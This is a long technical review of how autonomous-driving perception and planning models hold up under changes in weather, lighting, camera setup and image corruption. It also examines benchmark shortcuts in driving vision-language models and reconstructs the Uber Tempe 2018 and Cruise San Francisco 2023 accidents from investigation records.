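The detailed results for BLIP-2 suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the daytime city recordings may just have contained harder roads. BLIP-2 completed 60.6% of drives in the dry city by day, but 84.8% in the city at night and 80.7% in the city in rain. VISTA replays real drives, so changing the weather or light can also change the route. The BLIP-2 averages in the first table are also sensitive to single environments, because they rest on only five, seven and three of them. Without the dry daytime city, the average after one change would be 96%.

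The very large falls when season and time change together also need caution. Testing a change from spring to summer requires a model trained in spring, and the only one the paper describes learned from five recordings and had the lowest average of the models compared. The fall of 84.6% from autumn to spring may come from a model trained on a single recording. There is good evidence that city streets and darkness are the main difficulties for the summer-trained models, but the ranking of pairs of changes is much less certain.

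### What different training data bought

Mallak and Maalouf also trained the plain ViT separately on five recordings from each of three environments. In changed conditions, the summer model averaged 52.4%, the snow-trained winter model 50.9%, and the spring model 45.4%. The winter model reached 98% after a single change, which they take as evidence that snow is good training for isolated changes. That figure appears to come from one test environment, the same snowy road with animals in place of cars.

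In the paper's main result on data quantity, increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14 raised performance by 11.8 points, but the 5 recordings came from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A model trained on a single autumn recording reached 51.5%, nearly as much as the model trained on five summer recordings.

Varied training data helped more when it filled a specific gap. Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 model's training raised its success in the dry daytime city from 60.6% to 70.1%, while success in the original environment fell only from 100% to 98.3%. With daytime city drives added as well, success in the rainy city reached 93.1%, up from 80.7% with the original training data, but on snowy rural roads it fell from 99.1% to 94.1%. This agrees with the earlier finding for CLIP that the kinds of pictures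 matter more than their number.

### The same scene through different cameras

A car maker may want to use one perception system in a sports car and a lorry, whose cameras sit at different heights and point in different directions. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the cameras change. They recorded the movements of all traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator, and replayed the same 115 scenes with 14 camera arrangements, called rigs. The basic rig had eight cameras with a 65-degree field of view. Five variants changed the cameras' angles, positions, field of view or number. The other eight rigs were for vehicles ranging from a sports car with four 120-degree cameras to a fire engine.

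They trained four object detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others, computing

relative loss = (score on own rig − score on new rig) ÷ score on own rig.

The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are wrong. Three of the four detectors lost nearly all of their score when tested with a field of view outside their training. The geometry suggests that they misjudged distance. At the same image width, a car 20 metres away looks as small through a 90-degree lens as a car 31 metres away does through a 65-degree one, so a network that has learned to judge distance from apparent size will put the car in the wrong place when the lens changes.

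Training on several rigs helped only partly. One detector was trained on images from six rigs, with no more images in total than a single rig supplies. On three rigs absent from its training data, it still scored 38%, 71% and 48% below detectors trained on those rigs.

Bader and colleagues also propose a way to predict such losses from the camera specifications alone. For each pair of cameras, one from each rig, they compute

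C = a × difference in position + b × difference in direction + c × difference in field of view.

They match the cameras to minimize the total, average C over the matched pairs, and combine the result with a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras. On rigs not used to set the weights, this distance ranked the losses fairly well for three detectors (correlations of 0.72 to 0.80) but hardly at all for the fourth (0.10).

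The paper concludes that position matters most because it received the largest weight, but the three differences are in different units, so their weights can't be compared by size. The most harmful camera change depends on the detector. For BEVDet, removing the position term left the correlation about as good as before, whereas removing the field of view cut it from 0.72 to 0.33. For PETR, position was the essential term.

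Because the scenes are identical, the change in camera geometry alone must have caused the losses. Mallak and Maalouf's recorded drives cannot isolate the effect of night or city streets in this way. The benchmark does not show whether the failure was in the encoder or in the later stage that places its features in space. The detectors were also not strong, since the best averaged only 0.163 on its own camera rig.

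### How far away a detector is dependable

How early a detector notices the car ahead matters more to a driver than its average score. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures this in metres. The researchers drove a camera-equipped car towards a parked red sedan and a dummy pedestrian on a test road in Virginia where towers can produce rain. They collected 1,231 photographs, taken from 4 to about 250 metres away.

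For each photograph they multiply the detector's confidence by how well its box overlaps the true one, which gives a quality score y between 0 and 1. They fit a smooth curve μ(x) for the average score at distance x and estimate the spread σ(x), allowing it to change along the road. Treating the scores as normally distributed, they define

PCD = the greatest x at which P(y > y₀) > p₀,

where the user chooses the required quality y₀ and the required probability p₀. Under that assumption the probability is Φ((μ(x) − y₀) / σ(x)), so unsteady detection shortens the distance whenever p₀ is above one half. Suppose the average score at 60 metres is 0.6 and the required quality is 0.5. With a spread of 0.1 the detector meets the requirement 84% of the time, and with a spread of 0.4 only 60%. The average PCD covers a range of values for both thresholds.

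The supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* lists these averages for five detectors not trained on the Virginia pictures. The figures below are for the sedan, in metres.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
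| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The best and worst of the five detectors on a clear day swapped ranks on a rainy night. The classifiers kept their order on the new ImageNet photographs, but these detectors did not, so their daytime scores don't help in choosing one for use at night.

The dummy pedestrian was harder to detect. On the rainy night, the average detection distance was 24.2 metres for GLIP and 4.6 metres for Deformable DETR. It was zero for all five of the other networks, which trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box. A car at 50 km/h that reacts after one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. These detection distances can only be roughly compared with that stopping distance, because the average includes strict thresholds. Jiang and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for emergency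 braking, which would let the car react from further away.

The measure agreed with standard scores in 11 of 16 comparisons. In the others, it could change the choice of detector. On the rainy night, DyHead had a slightly higher average precision for the sedan than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133), but Jiang and colleagues found that GLIP's detections were steadier and its dependable distance was longer, at 37 metres against 22. One weakness of the measure is that confidence scores are not comparable between networks, so a detector that is always right but reports low confidence gets a short distance.

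The experiment also included no clear night, so it is unknown how much of the night-time loss came from rain. The paper gives the rainfall as 64 millimetres an hour, while the supplement gives 20 and 40, all of which are heavy rain. The tests used one sedan, one dummy and one road, so the results are better suited to comparing detectors than to setting a safe speed.

### Passing a driving test without pictures

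Some developers want cars to use vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, partly because such models can explain their decisions in words. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the answers depend on the pictures at all.

The model DriveLM-Agent was fine-tuned on questions about street scenes, such as whether a particular vehicle is going ahead or turning. It answered 95.6% of these correctly. When Xie and colleagues replaced the whole visual representation with zeros, it still answered 90.7% correctly. Random guessing scored 27.6% and people scored 93.3%.

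The answers in the dataset are very unbalanced because most vehicles go ahead most of the time. If a share p of the right answers is "going ahead", a model that always gives that answer scores p. Fine-tuning on similarly unbalanced questions encourages the model to default to that answer, which then scores well on the test. This is a shortcut like recognizing cows by the grass behind them, but it requires no visual cue at all. In this test, seeing the road raised the score by just under five points.

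The trick worked less well for questions about the car's own next move. "Going straight" made up 78.6% of the steering answers, but these questions also asked about speed. The model got 35.9% right without visual features and 58.8% with pictures.

Xie and colleagues built a more balanced test from 200 moments in the same collection. On the questions about other road users, GPT-4o, a general chatbot from 2024, scored 59.0% with the real pictures and 59.5% with black ones. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% either way. The questions' wording may help a model guess, since it names the camera and gives the object's position in the picture. Other models did rely on the pictures. The larger version of Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without them. These models are old, but an unbalanced test has the same weakness when used on newer ones.

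Ignoring the picture also distorts measurements of robustness. When the team added snow, blur or camera faults to the pictures, people did clearly worse, while most models' scores hardly changed. A model that ignores the picture is unaffected by fog, and would even appear to have high effective robustness, the height above the line that Taori and colleagues measured. A steady score on damaged pictures is therefore evidence of robustness only if the score drops when the pictures are removed.

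The models rarely mentioned the damage unless the question mentioned it. When told that a camera had crashed, some replied that they could not determine the answer. Without that hint, the models often gave plausible answers, which supports the premise that there is often no sign of the loss.

### The RoboSense competition

Several of the same researchers used this benchmark in the RoboSense 2025 challenge, a contest in robust robot perception with 143 registered teams. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry for answering driving questions from damaged images scored 61.0, compared with 43.5 for the organisers' baseline. In another track, teams had to detect objects using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, with sensors in positions absent from the training data. The winner raised mean average precision from 0.605 to 0.784.

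Training procedure seems to have mattered more than architecture in several of these results. The winning team for driving questions kept an existing model's image encoder unchanged and trained the rest of the model on answers generated by a larger one. It also rebalanced the types of question and combined several models' answers by voting. In the lidar tracks, Kong and colleagues point to more varied training data and steadier training schedules among the leading entries. But a contest does not isolate causes, since entries can differ in several ways at once. The runner-up for driving questions used carefully designed prompts, but its model also had about ten times as many parameters as the baseline.

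The overall winner did worse than the baseline on multiple-choice perception questions in the final phase, scoring 53.1% against 78.6%. It made up the difference on other questions, including those about recognising the type of damage, where it got a perfect score.

### Do the results apply to production cars?

A manufacturer could object that none of these experiments tested its product. The driving models were trained on at most a few dozen recordings, and the Virginia detectors were not trained for that road. A production system may combine several cameras with radar or lidar, use data from moments earlier, and be designed not to operate in heavy rain. Software-generated rain streaks may also differ from real rain in ways that affect a network's output.

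This is a good reason not to apply the failure rates to commercial cars. Nobody can infer how often a commercial car leaves its lane from a 57% success rate in seven-second simulated drives. Some of the evidence also favours the manufacturer, since the models with large encoders lost far less performance than the small networks.

The objection is weaker against the comparisons between conditions. Mallak and Maalouf, like Bader and colleagues, trained and tested their models in the same simulator, so artificial-looking images alone cannot explain why scores fell when conditions changed. The Virginia photographs show real water on a real road. Unbalanced answers can inflate any model's score, however large its training set.

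A manufacturer that says its system differs from the models tested is probably right, but only the manufacturer can show by how much. It could test its system under the same combinations of factors and publish the results for each condition, using many routes in each so that the effect of night, for example, is not confused with the effect of a different road.

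## Replacing a driving model's encoder with one trained on far more images

In the simulated drives described above, models with large pretrained encoders kept far more of their performance in changed conditions than small networks did. This supports the reply that better encoders can solve the problem, but the road in those drives often changed along with the weather or light. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed only the appearance of each scene. They then replaced the encoders of three driving models with DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder from Meta, and measured how much steadier the models became.

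### One road in ten appearances

The navdream benchmark builds on NAVSIM, a collection of real city drives that leaves out easy moments such as standing still. Each of its 2,304 scenes has pictures from three cameras at the front of the car. Flux, an image-generating model, altered every picture in ten ways: heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, sunrise, sunset, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, a faded vintage photograph and the toy-like graphics of a driving simulator. It was meant to leave the cars, kerbs and lanes where they were.

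Wang and colleagues treat a scene as a combination of appearance A and geometry G, whose joint distribution is

P(A, G) = P(A | G) · P(G).

A test on rainy recordings usually changes both appearance and geometry, because the rainy drives took place on different roads from the dry ones. A low score may then be due to the rain, or only to more complicated roads. If Flux preserved the geometry, all versions of a navdream scene share it, so any difference in scores must come from appearance.

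Each model plans the car's path for the next four seconds, and the plan receives

score = product of the penalty terms × weighted average of the quality terms.

The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. A zero on any of these terms makes the whole score zero. The quality terms include progress, lane keeping and comfort. The car never drives the planned path, so the test is not closed-loop.

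### Three planners before and after the swap

Of the three driving models, LTF computes a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines noisy versions of 20 typical paths, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. Wang and colleagues tested each model with its original encoder, with that encoder also trained on five of the ten appearances, and with DINOv3 as the encoder. The table gives the scores out of 100 on original and changed images.

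| Original / changed images | Original encoder | Five appearances added to training | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 / 76.0 | 85.2 / 81.9 | 85.7 / 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 / 80.4 | 86.6 / 82.0 | 87.3 / 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 / 82.9 | 87.9 / 85.2 | 87.8 / 87.2 |

With their original encoders, the models lost between 5.8% and 10.1% of their scores. With DINOv3, they lost 1.0% or less, although the planners had not trained on any of the changed appearances. Adding five appearances to the training data helped less than DINOv3 did, and it helped LTF the most.

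The paper reports scores for changed images only as averages over the other five appearances, but a safety case would need the score for each one. LTF's average loss of 8.5 points could mean a loss of 8.5 points in each appearance, or 42.5 points in one and none in the rest.

The models also failed in different ways. LTF left the drivable area more often, and its score for staying on it fell from 92.4 to 87.5. GTRS-Dense failed mostly by making less progress. Its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, and in one example it planned to barely move.

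The steady DINOv3 scores are good evidence that Flux preserved the roads. The scoring uses the original positions of cars and kerbs, so if Flux had moved them much, the scores would have fallen with any encoder. A planner's scores could also stay steady if it ignored the cameras and relied on the car's speed, much as DriveLM-Agent answered questions without pictures. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, because changing only how LTF processes DINOv3's features moved its score on NAVSIM's ordinary test by five points.

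The swap is less "plug-and-play" than the paper describes, because it also needs a suitable adapter, a small trained network between DINOv3 and each planner that compresses the features. With a two-layer adapter, LTF scored 81.4 on the ordinary test, below the 84.7 it had reached with its original encoder. A deeper adapter with a convolutional part raised the score to 86.6.

### How DINOv3 learned without labels

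DINOv3's training was self-supervised, meaning the training signal came from the pictures themselves. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion that cover many subjects evenly. They added others, including ImageNet and a collection of street-level photographs. The training repeats four steps.

1. Cut two large and eight small crops from a picture.
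2. Pass the crops through two versions of the network, called the student and the teacher, which sort them into learned categories that have no names.
3. Adjust the student so that its answer for one crop matches the teacher's answer for another crop of the same picture. The teacher's own weights are a moving average of the student's.
4. Hide some patches of the picture from the student and adjust it to match the teacher's features for those patches.

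A small crop of a wheel and a large crop of the whole car share few pixels. To match the teacher's output, the student has to represent what the crops have in common, which is the car. DINO-type training usually also changes the crops' colours and blurs some of them at random, so exact colour and sharpness become poor clues. Both the cropping and these changes may favour features that stay stable when appearance changes.

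But two crops of one picture show the same weather, so this procedure doesn't directly train the encoder to produce the same features for a street in sun and in rain. The variety of the training pictures may contribute as much to its robustness as the method does. Instagram has many pictures with snow, sunsets and vintage filters, so DINOv3 had probably seen appearances like navdream's before, although the planners had not.

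A planner also needs to know where things are, and long training made this worse. The network kept getting better at naming whole pictures, but after about 200,000 steps its patch features became less useful for marking out objects. Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with a method called Gram anchoring, which adds the penalty

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

Each row of X_S contains the student's features for one patch of an image, and the matching row of X_G contains the features from an earlier version of the network. Training can change the features as long as patches that were similar to each other stay similar. The finished network has 6.7 billion parameters, and driving researchers use smaller networks trained to imitate it.

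### What the feature maps show

Wang and colleagues also compared the encoders' features directly. They converted each image patch's list of numbers to a colour, using the few combinations of numbers that vary most. When a scene's appearance changed, DINOv3's colour map stayed much the same, while the map from GTRS-Dense's original encoder became fragmented. They also plotted the patches so that similar ones were close together. DINOv3's patches from the same spot in the scene formed tight clusters across appearances, but the original encoder's patches were scattered.

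These plots are consistent with the driving scores but are much weaker evidence. The cluster plot covers selected regions of a single scene, and both methods discard most of each patch's numbers. Even a useless encoder could form perfect clusters in any weather if it output only each patch's position. It would detect no cars, so its driving score would be low.

Tidy attention maps are not a reliable sign of a good encoder. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in bad weather, reports that the maps of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, contain many artifacts. Yet detectors built on DINOv2 did far better in bad weather than older detectors.

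### Why the encoder stays frozen

Wang and colleagues froze DINOv3, so training on driving data changed only the adapter and the planner. To test whether freezing mattered, they trained LTF in two ways with a smaller version of DINOv3.

| LTF with the smaller DINOv3 | Ordinary NAVSIM test | navdream, original images | navdream, changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
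| Encoder fine-tuned | 86.8 | 86.4 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning the encoder lowered the score on the changed images by 4.6 points, more than half of the frozen encoder's gain over LTF's original encoder. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because the two versions use the same encoder and differ only in whether it was frozen. The main results mix several causes, since DINOv3 is much larger than the encoders it replaced and was trained on different images with a different method. The fine-tuned version scored slightly higher on the ordinary test, so a developer using only that test would have picked it.

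*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) had already offered an explanation. It compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only its last layer. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on images like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy on ten test sets that differed from it (59.3% against 66.2%).

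An invented example, modeled loosely on the proof, shows the mechanism. Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe an image, and the right answer is their sum. The pretrained encoder computes exactly this sum, z = x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies z by a number v that starts at zero. In all the training images x₂ is 0, as if it measured something that appears only at night.

With a frozen encoder, training raises v to 1, and the answers are right for every image, including those from the night. With fine-tuning, the encoder's weight on x₁ grows at the same time as v. Training in very small steps ends at

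z = 1.27 x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.79.

The answers on the training images are still perfect, because 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1. But x₂ now counts for 0.79 instead of 1, although training didn't change its weight in the encoder. This happens because the head adjusted to features that changed only for familiar images.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. As a remedy, they tested training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so there would be nothing left to correct. On the real datasets, this method gave the best average accuracy, 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on changed ones.

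### When freezing helps

The theory predicts that freezing has an advantage over fine-tuning when the pretrained features are good and the new conditions differ a lot from the training data. Fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely copied the original data, one of which was the new ImageNet test. Recent driving results mostly fit this pattern.

*DA-WAM* (2026) compared the two approaches on NAVSIM's ordinary test, using four encoders from another self-supervised family, V-JEPA 2.1. Fine-tuning scored higher with all four, by 1.9 to 6.4 points. Kumar and colleagues would expect this result because the test roads resemble the training roads.

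*FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Waymo recordings of rare situations and an encoder taken from a large vision-language model. The driving model scored 8.17 out of 10 with the encoder frozen and 8.13 with it fine-tuned. The paper describes the frozen approach as significantly better, but a difference of 0.04 points is very small. Freezing improved the planned paths more clearly, reducing their average distance from the reference path over five seconds from 2.19 to 1.88 metres. However, the training and test scenes came from the same collection, so the experiment is weak evidence of how either approach handles changes in appearance. Freezing did worse when the features were weaker. An encoder pretrained only on ImageNet scored 7.39 when frozen, while a fine-tuned one of the same size scored 7.79.

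Light adaptation can do better than either extreme. The detectors in *GIFT* learned only from clear daytime images and then faced fog, rain at dusk, rain at night and clear nights. With a frozen DINOv2 the average score was 54.1. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, reached 54.9. The paper's own method reached 59.4. It changes the weights mainly through reflections,

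H = I − 2vvᵀ, where v has length 1,

which preserve lengths and angles, so weight vectors that pointed in similar directions still do.

The paper concludes that preserving this geometry is crucial for robustness, but its own figures make that less certain. A rival method, Cauvis, disturbed the relations between features more than LoRA did (0.19 against 0.11 on the paper's measure) and still scored higher, at 57.5. Both methods also beat the frozen encoder, so small changes to an encoder evidently don't have to ruin it, and some teach it useful things about roads.

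The amount of driving data probably matters as well. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of spotting manipulated photographs, found that full fine-tuning of DINOv3 collapsed when training data were scarce but came within 2.1 points of LoRA when the data were plentiful and varied. A company with recordings from many climates may therefore lose less by fine-tuning than these academic experiments suggest. *DriveZero* (2026) took a middle course between freezing DINOv3 and fine-tuning all of it by adding LoRA to the frozen encoder. It scored 94.55 on an older version of the NAVSIM metric, though again on familiar-looking images.

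### Light that never reached the sensor

If darkness or a dirty lens leaves no trace of a pedestrian in the image, then by the data processing inequality, no encoder can produce a representation that contains information about that pedestrian.

navdream cannot test this, because Flux repainted pictures in which the camera had already recorded every car and kerb. The digital noise imitates a camera struggling in low light, but it covers a picture that had enough light. None of the ten appearances is night, although darkness was one of the two most harmful single changes in Mallak and Maalouf's drives.

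*Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested four detectors, each built on a different DINO encoder, on real photographs. Their scores ranged from 65.9 to 73.3 in fog but only from 36.4 to 38.7 at night, so the choice of encoder made little difference in the dark.

Missing light may not explain all of that loss. In *GIFT*, adapting the same encoder better raised the score for rainy nights from 42.6 to 49.9, so those images contained information that the frozen version had not used. How much a given car can recover depends on its cameras and headlights, and adding another kind of sensor may help more than a second encoder would.

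### Hazards visible only as appearance

Ice and standing water barely change the shape of a road. A driver notices them by a shine or a darker patch, which an appearance-invariant encoder is supposed to remove. If the representation depended only on the geometry G, the planner would receive the same numbers for a dry road and an icy one and would drive the same way on both.

navdream would reward this. Its instructions to Flux ask for "slippery ground" in heavy rain and for snow-covered ground in heavy snow, but the reference path is still the one that a human drove in the original conditions. Nothing in the score accounts for grip. If snow allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows from the 33 metres calculated earlier to about 62. A planner that slowed down for the snow would lose points for progress. GTRS-Dense lost progress with its original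 encoder, and the score cannot show whether any of that was sensible caution. The example in which it almost stopped looks more like confusion.

DINOv3 is not perfectly invariant to appearance, so it may well preserve the shine of a wet road. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested separately whether DINO-type features retain details of appearance and whether they match between views of the same thing. Variants of Gram anchoring could improve one without consistently improving the other. So features that stay stable when a scene's appearance changes don't show whether the encoder has kept information about the road surface. A developer could test that by training a small head on the frozen features to tell wet, icy and dry roads apart. The planner would also need training examples in which drivers slow down on wet or icy roads.

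### Unfamiliar objects

DINOv3 learned from images without labels for how a driver should respond to them. It may represent a person lying in the road similarly in sunshine and in snow, but the planner must still learn from driving data that this shape is a person and that the car has to stop. If the driving data contain no such case, a stable representation can lead the planner to make the same wrong decision in any weather.

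The detection examples in *GIFT* show that good features don't prevent semantic errors, even on common objects. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the detector reported a nonexistent person in three of the four conditions and mistook a truck for a car.

The planners also still have trouble in difficult situations. On a harder NAVSIM test, which adds computer-generated views and other road users who react, DINOv3 raised LTF's score from 25.2 to 30.4 and GTRS-Dense's from 45.4 to 46.7. Keeping the original encoders and adding five appearances to their training gave similar scores, 30.2 and 46.8. In Waymo's public contest, the frozen-encoder model by Dong and colleagues came second on a set of hand-picked edge cases, with 7.09 points to the leader's 8.69, although the two were only 0.19 points apart overall.

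## Two driverless-car accidents with a detailed public record: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The experiments above mostly give average scores, which rarely show how one wrong output leads to the next. Accident investigators can sometimes follow that sequence, because self-driving cars log what their software computes. Two accidents have an unusually full public record. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Both cars carried lidar as well as cameras, so their software did not depend on pictures alone.

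### Tempe, 18 March 2018

In 2018, Uber's self-driving division was testing a modified Volvo XC90 on a mapped route through Tempe. At 9:58 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 72 km/h with a human operator in the driver's seat and hit her at 63 km/h, killing her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

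| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
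| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0 | | Impact |

The car detected her early enough, at a distance of about 107 metres, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact.

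### How a change of class erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. The past positions supply the speed. If an object was at sideways position y₁ at time t₁ and at y₂ at time t₂, its sideways speed is

v = (y₂ − y₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

and after a further time t it should be at y₂ + v·t. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no speed, so after most changes the software treated the woman as standing still. The driving program that Piazzoni and colleagues tested in simulation failed to brake for a similar reason. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, a person crosses one of that road's lanes in under three seconds.

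When the woman's classification stayed the same for a moment, the software made a different error because it relied on the typical goal for that class. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and disregarded them unless they were already in the car's path.

The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it had to use a person's measured movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do so only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and its training course prepared operators for them.

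The NTSB gives two explanations for why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, which would mean that location influenced the classification. That influence could have come from a rule written by an engineer or from a learned shortcut, since crosswalks are a good but imperfect clue to pedestrians. In another passage, the NTSB describes an ordinary recognition failure in a system that could identify pedestrians, but with difficulty. Either explanation would suggest a poor representation, unless the crosswalk effect came from an engineer's rule.

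Darkness may have contributed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, explains that the software combined lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, so the cameras probably helped little before then. People could see much further. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the spot reported seeing a stand-in for her from 194 metres away.

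### The delay before braking

Uber limited automatic braking to a = 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by at most j = 5 metres per second squared each second. From a speed v, stopping therefore takes

distance = v·t₁ − j·t₁³/6 + (v − j·t₁²/2)² / (2a),

where t₁ = a/j is the time needed to reach full braking. At the car's speed of 19.9 metres per second this comes to about 42 metres. The logged speeds put the car at that distance from the woman 2.2 seconds before impact. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, at 2.6 seconds, the car could still have stopped if the predicted path had been right. The software recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds, a full second too late to stop within its own limits.

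The software then held back braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could have caused needless violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed to respond to that situation by sounding an alarm and slowing the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

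By a rough calculation, immediate braking would have reduced the speed at which the car hit the pedestrian from 63 km/h to about 37. This assumes that the car started to brake 1.2 seconds before the crash, with the same maximum deceleration but the faster build-up of 20 metres per second squared each second that Uber later allowed. The pedestrian would also have had slightly more time to walk clear.

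The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their brake commands could conflict. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation, braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so braking hard immediately accounted for much of the benefit.

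### The operator and Uber

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. Each car carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber removed the second so that it could run more cars. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

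The Tempe accident is evidence against relying on human supervision to make up for unreliable perception. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation, because people come to trust the system and grow complacent. A company that uses a supervisor as its main safeguard therefore has to show that the supervisor is watching.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise commissioned and released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). The public version leaves out many details of Cruise's perception software. A separate safety analysis, Koopman (2024), relies mainly on the same documents, so it is not an independent check on the facts.

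The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side at a green light. A woman crossing against the pedestrian signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h, 2.9 seconds later.

Before the first collision, perception worked well. The car had detected the woman more than half a minute earlier and classified her correctly, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, and did not account for what might happen if they hit each other.

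Within a second of the first impact, as the woman tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, the Cruise car's software began to classify and track her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The software still detected occupied space ahead, though it could not track what was there, so the car started to brake and steer. It did so only 0.25 seconds before contact, which reduced its speed by less than 1 km/h.

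Exponent calculated that to avoid her, the software would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in the lane. It estimated that a driver surprised at night needs two to three seconds to react and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Software reacts faster, and if the planner had responded to the Nissan's collision by braking, it would have had about two seconds to do so. Exponent lists this failure to anticipate the danger as a contributing factor.

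### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

The car's behaviour after it hit her is harder to excuse. Exponent's account gives the following sequence.

1. The software detected a collision and checked its tracking data to find out which part of the car the object had hit.
2. The lidar units that supplied this data could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The recorded position was therefore wrong, and the software concluded that the impact was on the side.
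3. For a side impact, the design called for the car to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.
4. The car came to a stop 1.8 seconds after contact, already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.
5. The car reached 12 km/h and dragged the woman about six metres.

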